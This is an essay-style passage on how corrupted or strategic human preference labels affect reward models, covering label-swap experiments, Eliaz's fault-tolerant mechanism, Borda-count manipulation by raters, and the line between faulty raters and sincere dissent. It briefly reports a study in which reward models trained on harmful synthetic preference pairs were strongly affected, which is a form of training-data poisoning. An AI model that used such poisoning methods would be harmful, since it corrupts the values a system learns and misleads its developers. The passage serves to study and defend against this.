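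The method's strongest guarantee requires that the answers the company gets from a chatbot account for nearly all the similarity between the answers raters get from one. This condition failed on two datasets of subjective labels. A weaker condition held when the company and the raters used the same model. It is enough to detect raters who copy the chatbot or click at random, but not those who form an opinion first and then decide when to replace it with the chatbot's. The method still assumes that the questions are statistically alike.

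### How much damage do corrupted comparisons do?

Wu trained two kinds of reward model on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. One had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion. Swapping 10 per cent of the pairs lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a company would probably not notice.

Another measure, the reward margin, was more sensitive. It is the difference between the scores the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers. The margin fell by half when 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 33 per cent for the larger one. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, 11 per cent of the model's preferences flipped. Earlier research had found reward models robust to random errors below 30 or 40 per cent, but measuring accuracy alone can miss much of the damage.

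The harm from labelling errors depends on which pairs they affect as well as how many there are. Wu compared swaps in the clearest 30 per cent of pairs with swaps in the most ambiguous 30 per cent. In the smaller model, swaps in the clearest pairs flipped 23 per cent of preferences, while swaps in the most ambiguous pairs flipped 40 per cent. The latter were nearly as harmful as swapping half of all labels at random, which flipped 44 per cent.

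To test the effect on the answers users would get, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to select the best answer to each. A reward model trained on clean data then scored the selected answers. With half the labels swapped, the selected answers were no better than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to select from.

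*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) examined harmful advice instead of random errors. It compared reward models and language models trained on the same 1,000 synthetic preference pairs, which covered eight subjects, including medicine, law and home safety. The reward models were much more affected than any of the language models. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if harmful pairs were a small part of a large dataset.

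### Is it a fault or a dissenting view?

Honest people are likely to disagree when two answers are about equally good, so a company that tries to remove errors from the most ambiguous pairs risks removing sincere opinions too. This problem arises because the definition of a faulty agent includes anyone whose aims the designer doesn't know.

In Eliaz's simpler version, where the non-faulty agents all share one ranking, the faulty agents need not make any mistakes. He calls the non-faulty agents "natives" and the faulty ones "foreigners". The planner can't identify the foreigners or exclude them, but if there are fewer than n/2 − 1 of them, the planner can still base the outcome only on the natives' preferences. He also mentions planners who care only about a "privileged" group, whose members might share a religion or political affiliation.

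This version tolerates faults by ignoring a minority of raters. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to someone whose parent has just died, one gentle, one practical, and one a mixture of the two. Sixty raters like the gentle answer best, then the mixed one, then the practical one. The other 40 like the mixed answer best, then the practical one, and find the gentle one useless. A rule that chooses whatever a majority ranks first would select the gentle answer no matter what the 40 reported.

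Ordinary preference training may give the minority more influence. An and Du note that it often works like a Borda count, a voting rule in which each rater gives an answer one point for every alternative they rank below it. The mixed answer wins with 140 points, against 120 for the gentle one and 40 for the practical one. This seems a reasonable compromise, because 40 people strongly dislike the gentle answer.

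But suppose the 40 really like the gentle answer second best. If they said so, it would win by 160 points to 140. By ranking it last, they can make the mixed answer win instead. Their reports are identical to those of the sincere minority, so any rule that picks the mixed answer for one group also picks it for the other.

There is a strong argument for accepting that a fault-tolerant rule will sometimes override honest people. If a company protects a particular minority, attackers can pretend to belong to it. Majority voting also overrides minorities, and few people consider that a defect when a group has to make a single decision. Some unusual reports are also worthless, such as those from a contractor who deliberately picks the worst answer.

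A developer may also have good reasons to exclude sincere preferences. If a few raters really prefer instructions that could get someone hurt, the finished model shouldn't reflect this. If a hospital wants a model that answers as doctors would, the model should follow the doctors even if some people on the panel have lied about their qualifications. The hospital's doctors are then a privileged group in Eliaz's sense, which seems acceptable.

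The first reason to doubt these assumptions is that raters often disagree honestly. Wu cites research in which raters' preferences diverged on more than 30 per cent of examples because of systematic factors, not random noise. Kohli makes the same point about judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, where one might expect people to agree more. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites studies suggesting that 20 to 40 per cent of preference pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. These figures are similar enough to suspect that researchers sometimes classify the same disagreement as systematic in one study and as corruption in another.

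The method in *Two Minds Better Than One* can also confuse random errors with minority preferences. It treats a comparison as "non-robust" if the reward model keeps failing to fit it during training. Random errors meet this criterion, but the comparisons of a consistent minority might too, because a model that learns mainly from the majority will keep predicting the opposite.

Removing dissent also has different consequences from removing errors, because anyone can make careless mistakes, while dissenting views may come repeatedly from the same people. Suppose that 15 per cent of raters belong to a religious community and prefer different answers to questions about family life. If the company filters out their comparisons, the remaining raters agree more and the company's quality figures improve, but the model gets worse for that same community every time.

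The theorem doesn't account for this harm, because it defines an acceptable outcome by the natives' preferences alone. A hospital can justify its choice of whose preferences count, but a company whose chatbot is meant for everyone has no comparable reason to treat the largest group of raters as natives, particularly if its contractors come from a few countries and its users are worldwide. A rule that only tolerates faults also doesn't address differences in preferences or factors specific to individual users, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list as separate obstacles to learning a reliable reward model.

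Overriding a minority seems acceptable when there is a correct answer, a safety standard or a specific group that the model should serve. It is much harder to defend when the company claims to be finding out what people in general prefer.

The dilemma would be less serious if companies could separate faulty raters from dissenters by other means. Questions with obvious answers help by catching people who click at random. Checks for unusually fast responses may catch them too, and 28 of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues mentioned such speed as a sign of AI use. Neither check penalises someone merely for having unusual taste, but a careful saboteur can pass both.

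Asking raters to confirm or explain their choices can be an unreliable check. In Wu's study, 50 participants chose between pairs of answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them noticed none. Their explanations for swapped choices were similar in length and timing to those for their real choices.

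The raters may have trusted the page, since it didn't show the two answers side by side. Even so, a rater who later defends the opposite choice isn't necessarily faulty. Some raters may never have had a firm preference, and a disagreement between them is then neither a fault nor a dissenting view.

Signs of AI use are ambiguous too. According to International Business Times, OpenAI's contractors who review other people's work are not allowed to use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. The reviewers instead look for patterns such as repetitive phrasing and heavy use of dashes, which also occur in human writing. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-generated answers, 25 excluded the affected data and 17 blocked the workers. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that such measures can punish people on weak evidence and discard valid answers.

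### What do the limits mean for 1,000 raters?

Suppose that a company has 1,000 raters and compares the numbers of faults that the earlier theorems allow.

| Approach | Faulty raters allowed | What it protects | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliaz's mechanism | 498 | An acceptable outcome and the incentive to follow instructions | Raters know one another's preferences |
| BAR protocols | 332 | A shared record that members keep without a central organiser | Controlled membership and known motives |
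| Median | 499 | A limit on how far faulty reports can move one number | Fewer than half the reports are faulty |
| Payments for mutual information | 1 | The incentive to report truthfully for money | Similar tasks and raters who care only about pay |

The first three limits come from f < n/2 − 1, f ≤ (n − 2)/3 and the requirement that faulty reports stay in the minority. The last is 1/900 of the crowd. The approaches solve different problems, so these limits alone can't rank them, even though the median tolerates the largest share of faulty raters and the payments by far the smallest. A company that stores all the comparisons on its own server doesn't need its raters to maintain a shared record. Payments don't influence a rater who cares only about the model, and someone who cares only about the fee has no reason to respond to the median.

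The limits also differ in how much protection remains when the company reaches them. With 498 faulty agents, Eliaz's mechanism still produces an outcome that the social choice rule accepts. With 499 faulty reports, the median stays within the range of the honest ones but can be at either end. With 500, the faulty raters can move it as far as they like in at least one direction. The limit of one faulty rater, by contrast, comes from the learning algorithm behind the payments. A second faulty rater might do no harm, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

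The evidence on real crowds doesn't show which of the four limits a company would stay within. If 1 per cent of its 1,000 raters are faulty, as on the better survey platforms, those ten raters exceed only the limit for the payments. At 16 per cent, the highest figure for Mechanical Turk, the company would still be within the other three limits. At 56 per cent, as in the study of pronouns, it would exceed all four.

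What counts as a fault also depends on the approach. Suppose that, of 1,000 raters, 60 are careless and 450 sincerely disagree with the remaining 490. In Eliaz's version with natives and foreigners, the dissenters count as faulty, so there are 510 faults and the guarantee fails. With the median, only the 60 careless raters count as faulty, far fewer than the 499 it can tolerate. But if the two honest camps are at opposite ends of the scale, those 60 can still decide which camp's rating becomes the median.
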